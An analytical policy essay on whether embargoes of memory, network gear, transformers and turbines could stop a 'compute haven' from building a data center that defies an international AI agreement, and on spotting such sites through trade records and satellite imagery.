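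Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an AI agreement can't impose duties on a state that hasn't consented. But it can oblige its members not to trade with outsiders. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, bans members from trading the chemicals it controls with non-members, and the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts some sales to non-members. No government has challenged the Montreal Protocol's trade bans at the WTO. However, those bans cover the dangerous substances themselves, and a ban on electrical transformers would cover goods much less directly connected to the harm.

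### A German turbine and a Malaysian-made transceiver

Suppose a haven orders a 50 MW turbine from a factory in Germany and a batch of 800G transceivers from a Chinese company's factory in Malaysia. No law initially stops either sale, because the haven isn't under sanctions, the buyer is a state company, and both products are ordinary commercial goods.

Germany's consent matters far more than the origin of the turbine's parts, because Germany could stop the sale by itself, at least for a time. It could order the sale blocked for six months while it sought EU sanctions, or replace that order with a German regulation. The American parts would give the United States jurisdiction only if it put the haven in Group E and the parts exceeded 10% of the turbine's value.

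A ban on direct sales would not be enough. Siemens sold gas turbines for a power plant on the Russian mainland under contracts that prohibited their use in Crimea, where EU sanctions forbade such deliveries. In 2017 the Russian buyer moved four of them to Crimea. Siemens sued in Moscow and lost, and the EU sanctioned people and companies involved, but the turbines went into service there. Germany would therefore have to watch sales to the haven's neighbors as well, and be ready to refuse a buyer who had no convincing site for the machine.

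The transceivers involve more governments. Malaysia controls the port, but its Strategic Trade Act mainly covers listed goods and unlisted goods for weapons of mass destruction. Malaysia can act quickly when it wants to, as it did in July 2025 when it began to require permits for exports of advanced American AI chips. But its ministers have often said that they recognize only UN sanctions, so it might refuse to enforce an American or European list.

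China's export law applies most clearly to goods that leave China. It might cover the Malaysian modules because their lasers contain controlled Chinese materials, if Beijing wrote a rule for that purpose. Chinese officials could more simply tell the parent company not to sell. The United States could claim jurisdiction over the modules because of their signal processors, but it would then be trying to enforce its law on a Chinese company in Malaysia, perhaps against the wishes of the Chinese and Malaysian governments.

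If Malaysia joined the AI agreement and accepted a duty to withhold equipment, its customs officers could stop modules classified under customs code 8517.62 at the airport. A Chinese company could still ship the same modules from China unless China had accepted the same duty. A Security Council resolution would bind Germany, Malaysia and China, though each would still have to enforce it.

Timing helps the haven more with the transceivers than with the turbine. A turbine takes years to arrive, so the German government could intervene long after the order. The transceivers could leave on the next cargo flight, probably before the Malaysian government had decided which law to use.

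## Which of these inputs could serve as enforcement levers?

Only some proposals for AI agreements would restrict trade in hardware, and those focus on chips and chip-making machines rather than a data center's other equipment. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 research questions, including which levers exist besides computing power and security. A few companies dominate the markets for some of the other inputs, but a data center needs so little of each that even a small leak in trade restrictions could supply it.

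### What proposed agreements restrict

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, members need authorization from the agreement's technical body to sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to a non-member, and the body refuses by default. Any other chip made with a 28-nanometer or finer process also needs authorization. The United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could block a sale alone.

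The 28-nanometer line would cover more than processors, because manufacturers also use finer processes for HBM, modern switch chips and probably the signal processors in fast transceivers. But the draft doesn't specify whether selling a finished switch counts as selling the chip inside it. If it does, the rule would also cover most phones and laptops, and the technical body would have to exempt a large part of the world's electronics trade. If it doesn't, a haven could buy switches freely.

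Transformers and turbines fall outside these trade rules either way. The draft defines "AI hardware" to include networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment, but it uses the term mainly for enforcement. A member that breaks the agreement may have to give up its AI hardware, and members may attack a non-member's AI hardware as a last resort. No article forbids selling networking and power equipment to the non-member beforehand.

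Members could still agree on a wider embargo, because the draft lists trade restrictions and economic sanctions among the steps that should normally come before an attack. They would probably do so only after finding evidence of forbidden work, and by then the haven might already have its transformers and switches.

The other proposals have fewer trade rules. Koopmanschap and Barten group the hardware restrictions in their eight proposals into five kinds:

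| Restriction | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | 3 |
| Export controls on chip-making equipment | 2 |
| Limits on chip production | 2 |
| Export controls on other chips | 1 |
| Limits on non-members' access to cloud computing | 1 |

None of the five covers network or power equipment. The survey merges similar policies and leaves out papers that introduce only one policy, so someone may have suggested such a control elsewhere. Five of the eight proposals would monitor power consumption to find hidden data centers, but they don't include withholding the equipment that supplies the power.

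Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues for narrow restrictions that would leave most small-scale and non-AI computing alone. Under the paper's proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", members would withhold state-of-the-art AI chips from countries that didn't meet international safeguards, including would-be compute havens, and could resume sales once a country complied.

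### How the five inputs compare

The table rates each input on the five tests for a lever. "Strong" means that the answer helps the coalition.

| Test | HBM | Switches | Transceivers | Transformers | Gas turbines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of supply without China | fair: CXMT is small but growing | weak: Huawei makes its own | weak: China makes most | weak: China is the largest producer | fair: three companies lead, but others exist |
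| Control of supply with China | strong | strong for new models | strong for new models | weak: too many countries make them | fair |
| Holders' willingness to cooperate | strong: Korean companies already follow US rules | fair | uncertain: depends on Beijing | weak: needs too many governments | fair |
| Lack of substitutes | fair: other memory is slower or holds less | weak: older and used models | weak: older and used models | weak: smaller units, the haven's own grid | weak: piston engines, existing plants |
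| Continuing need | fair: each new accelerator needs more | weak | weak | weak: units last 35 years or more | fair: parts and repairs |
| Low cost to the coalition | fair: China may retaliate | fair: China may retaliate | weak without China, strong with it | strong during the shortage | strong during the shortage |
| Overall, without China | fair, but affects all buyers of Chinese accelerators | weak | very weak | very weak | fair against a small country short of power, otherwise weak |
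| Overall, with China | strong | fair | fair | weak | fair against a small country short of power, otherwise weak |

One willing seller can outweigh several good answers, so the overall ratings are not averages. China's membership in the coalition matters most for transceivers and much less for transformers, which many other countries export. For turbines, the haven's power supply matters more than coalition membership.

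HBM's "strong" rating mostly reflects control over finished accelerators, since a haven would rarely buy loose memory.

Prices in China suggest how much a refusal to sell memory can achieve. Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*, reports an average HBM price of $1.67 per gigabit, which TrendForce expects to rise to $3.70 in 2027. A 24 GB stack holds 192 gigabits, so at the lower price it costs

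192 × $1.67 ≈ $321.

A Shenzhen broker quoted The Information a price of $4,000, about twelve times the average HBM price. At that price, the example site's memory would cost $2.1 billion instead of $168 million. The true premium could be much smaller, because this is one dealer's quote and the average covers all kinds of HBM.

### How small the example site's orders are

The example site would be a minor customer for every supplier:

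| Input | The site's order | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 524,288 stacks, about $168 million | about $80 billion in yearly HBM revenue | 0.2% |
| Switches | 5,120, about $256 million | about $62 billion in yearly revenue from Ethernet switches | 0.4% |
| Transceivers | 262,144 | 63 million forecast for 2026 | 0.4% |
| Transformers | three, about $7 million | $13.5 billion in yearly trade in units above 10 MVA | 0.05% |
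| Gas turbines | five, 250 MW in total | GE Vernova's backlog of 116 GW | 0.2% |

The revenue totals for HBM and switches are rough because each is a single quarter's figure multiplied by four. The HBM figure is the sum of Bernstein's estimates for the two Korean companies and an allowance for Micron. The switch figure is based on IDC's estimate that Huawei's $895 million was 5.8% of the market. The turbine backlog, which Martucci reported in July, includes reservations and covers several years of production, but the site's share would be about the same if it were measured against the yearly market that Siemens Energy expects.

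Such small shares make a refusal very hard to enforce. If a site needs a share *s* of one year's world output and has *T* years to buy it, the coalition has to control more than

1 − *s*/*T*

of the output to leave too little for the site. For transceivers, that is 99.6% if the haven has one year to buy and 99.8% if it has two. A coalition with the 90% that Fishman gives as typical of a true chokepoint would leave 24 times as many new modules as the site needs.

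The calculation overstates what a haven could get, because manufacturers outside the coalition have other customers and some capacity is committed in advance. Han (2026), in *HBM prices set to double in 2027 as AI demand and supply*, cites industry sources who say that long-term agreements are tying up a growing share of DRAM production. Even if the haven could obtain only a tenth of the transceivers made outside the coalition in one year, the coalition would need to control about 96% of world output, which is more than any plausible coalition without China would have.

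A shortage alone would not stop a determined buyer, because the haven can outbid someone else for a few thousand switches without noticeably affecting the market. The coalition has to prevent nearly every sale, including sales of used equipment, which yearly output figures don't include.

### The case for a broad embargo

Controls on accelerators may come too late. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The example site would need about 47,000 H100-equivalents, or 5% to 47% of that number. If a haven gets its accelerators from smugglers or an existing stock, refusing to sell it other equipment may be the only trade measure left.

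Delaying cheap transformers can also leave expensive accelerators idle. If the site's $1.3 billion of accelerators lose their value evenly over five years, each year without power costs the haven about $260 million. A coalition could cause that loss by holding up a $7 million transformer order.

Several refusals together may work better than one. Suppose the haven has a 70% chance of getting around each of five refusals. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of getting around all five is

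0.7⁵ ≈ 17%.

A broad embargo could also include refusing service, which would put pressure on the haven after its turbines had arrived.

These advantages shrink if one industrial country is willing to sell. China makes HBM, switches, transceivers and transformers, so the haven could get around four of the refusals through an agreement with Beijing. The chances of getting around each refusal are then far from independent. The delays also don't add up, because the haven can order everything at once. If turbines take three years and transformers two, it waits three years rather than five.

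Because idle accelerators are costly, the haven also has reason to pay almost any price for the equipment it lacks. Paying ten times the normal price for its transformers would cost an extra $63 million, about as much as leaving the accelerators idle for three months.

Policing so many products would be difficult. Controls on whole chapters of the customs code did not keep electronics out of Russia, which casts doubt on a plan that depends on stopping 99% of sales.

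### The case for concentrating on accelerators and HBM

Belfield argues that advanced chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each item on the lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A registry of the most advanced AI chips could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

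A narrow embargo would also affect fewer innocent buyers. Belfield cites an estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Inspectors can recognize these chips because, as Scher and colleagues point out, they have a large amount of HBM and special circuits for multiplying matrices. Transformers meant for data centers have no comparable identifying features.

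Belfield adds that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations quickly make them obsolete, so a country that wants to compete at the frontier has to keep buying new ones. By contrast, it can use the same transformer for several generations of chips.

Events since 2024 have weakened parts of this argument. Belfield expected smuggling to remain small and a Chinese supply chain for advanced chips to be years, if not decades, away. Huawei now sells large AI systems, CXMT has begun to make HBM3E on a small scale, and Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before the controls took effect. Even an embargo limited to a few companies can let many goods through if it starts late or omits China.

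Obsolescence also matters less when the haven's aim is to cross a fixed limit. With chips a third as fast, the example site would need 45 hours instead of 15 to perform 10²⁴ operations. Old accelerators would put the haven at a disadvantage against a leading company but would barely delay the run that the agreement forbids.

Manufacturers can also stretch scarce memory by putting less of it in each accelerator. *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026) reports that chip designers are considering memory stacks with eight layers instead of twelve. TrendForce expects the shorter stacks to cost 10 to 20% more for the same capacity. But the same number of dies fills 50% more stacks, and each stack can keep the same number of connections to the processor. An accelerator company that lost a third of its memory supply could therefore ship as many accelerators as before, each with less memory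 but similar bandwidth.

The narrow embargo is still the better permanent rule. Its main weakness is that China might sell accelerators to a haven, but a broad embargo without China has the same weakness. Broader restrictions add most if China has joined and the haven already has accelerators but no network or power supply for them. The coalition could then temporarily deny that haven fast switches, transceivers and turbines, without having to control the worldwide trade in electrical equipment in advance.

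### What refusing grid equipment would do to civilians

A refusal to sell transformers would deprive the public of far more equipment than the data center uses. Take a country with a peak demand of 10,000 MW and 20,000 MVA of substation transformers. If each lasts 35 years, its utilities have to replace about

20,000 MVA ÷ 35 ≈ 570 MVA a year.

The example site needs 210 MVA of equipment once, while a complete refusal would block about 27 times that amount over ten years, even if national demand did not grow. The government would decide who lost power when old units failed, and it could keep the data center running while hospitals and households went without.

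The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a duty to minimize harm to civilians and essential services during sabotage and military action, but has no equivalent for the trade restrictions that would come earlier. A coalition that added grid equipment to those restrictions would need its own safeguards, and the obvious ones all have gaps.

A size limit would let hospitals keep buying small transformers, but they also depend on the large transformers at their towns' substations. If the coalition refused to supply only units above 10 MVA, towns might be unable to replace those large transformers, while the haven could power the site with 14 units of exactly 10 MVA. Lowering the limit to 5 MVA would restrict many more ordinary customers, and the haven could still use 26 smaller units.

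The coalition could instead refuse equipment only for a named data center. This would do much less harm, but it might not stop the site, because a utility can install a new transformer in a town and send the town's old one to the data center. Buyers can also divert equipment directly, as when turbines that Siemens sold for the Russian mainland ended up in Crimea despite a contract that forbade it.

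Humanitarian exemptions could allow replacements without allowing the grid to expand. Under a rule from Scher and colleagues, members must treat a broken chip as if it worked until officials certify its destruction. A similar rule might help here, with a manufacturer delivering a new transformer only after its own engineers had confirmed that the old one was scrapped. This would preserve the existing supply to hospitals and homes, but it wouldn't help villages still waiting for electricity or stop the haven from diverting power it already had.

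### Retaliation and rival industries

Retaliation from a country outside the coalition could do more harm than the lost sales. If China stayed out and the United States tried to cut off the haven's supply of transceivers, China could restrict the transceivers and indium phosphide that American data centers need. Manufacturers outside China could replace only some of those transceivers, so the coalition would suffer long before the haven did.

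A haven could also have leverage over the coalition. Belfield expects that large buyers of AI chips, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might resent limits on their access. Either could use its energy exports or investments to push back, whereas a small, poor haven could do little. The coalition might then enforce its rules only against weak countries. That would fit a criticism Belfield anticipates, that such agreements unfairly divide the world into states that may have a technology and those that may not.

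Refusals also encourage other countries to find new suppliers. A haven is probably too small to build its own chip or turbine industry, but a larger country that fears being refused next might pay for one. This risk is greatest for the inputs that give the coalition the most control. Buyers can already choose among many transformer manufacturers, so a refusal would change little. They have fewer choices for HBM and large turbines, and refusing to supply one country could win customers for a new competitor.

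Clear conditions would reduce this risk, because a buyer has less reason to look elsewhere if it knows exactly which activity would end its access. Belfield would restore access to countries that came into compliance, and Scher and colleagues presume approval for AI chip sales among members. Countries would be less reassured if governments also used these controls in trade disputes, as the United States and China have done with several of their controls.

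### Equipment orders as evidence

Purchases of equipment that a coalition can't withhold may still reveal a site under construction. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest checking customs records for imports that exceed what a country's declared data centers need, and asking banks to report unusual purchases of AI hardware. Both methods work without the suspected country's consent, and a coalition could apply them to switches, transceivers and power equipment.

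Some of the information is already for sale. Industrial Info Resources, a market-data company, says in *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* that it is tracking more than $55 billion worth of projects that feature GE Vernova. Manufacturers know more because they design each large transformer for its buyer.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would give whistleblower protection to a supplier's employee who reported a hidden data center. But it only encourages members to help find dangerous AI work in non-member countries. A coalition that wanted regular reports on transformers or turbines would have to add a reporting requirement.

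The equipment a haven orders earliest is the weakest evidence of what it is building. It may order turbines three to five years before it needs them and transformers one or two years before, but either could be for a town. An order for 262,000 fast transceivers is much stronger evidence of a large computing site, but it may come only months before the site starts operating.

One order is therefore weak evidence. At $7 million each, the yearly trade in power transformers equals about 1,900 orders the size of the example site's. Suppose one of them is for a haven and investigators have a test that wrongly flags 5% of the rest. They will have about 95 false alarms:

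1,900 × 0.05 = 95.

If a second, independent clue also wrongly flags 5%, only about five suspicious sites remain, few enough for analysts to examine one by one. The second clue might be a new substation with no town or factory nearby, or a large import of network equipment by the same group of companies.

Satellites can provide that kind of clue for a large site. Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10 MW limit on a test in which image-recognition software found every data center above that size and missed all four below it, which drew 0.5 to 3.2 MW. They acknowledge that the limit rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

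Cooling equipment explains much of why larger data centers are easier to spot. A 10 MW data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters but usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building stands out. At 1 MW, operators typically use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. At 100 kW, the data center fits into a shipping container with no distinctive equipment outside.

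Splitting the example site into thirteen would put each part just under the limit, though cooling equipment might still reveal some of them. The total number of accelerators would stay the same, so sales records could reveal a total that satellites missed. The haven could hide the connection between the sites by buying through thirteen unrelated companies.

Wasil and colleagues describe other ways to hide a data center. A haven could bury it, release its heat into a large body of water, or put it inside a power plant, where its consumption would be harder to notice. The haven could also use shell companies to conceal payments and older chips to avoid customs checks. Such precautions take time and money, and each brings in more people who might talk. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively conceals data centers of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, nobody can rule out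 their existence. The example site falls within that range.

Refusing to sell equipment to a haven can deprive the coalition of evidence about it. If Siemens Energy refuses the haven's order, the haven may buy from a manufacturer that reports nothing. For transformers and other equipment with many sellers, the coalition would probably gain more by letting its companies accept orders and report them. For accelerators and HBM, it should refuse the sale, because the few possible sellers can still report the request.
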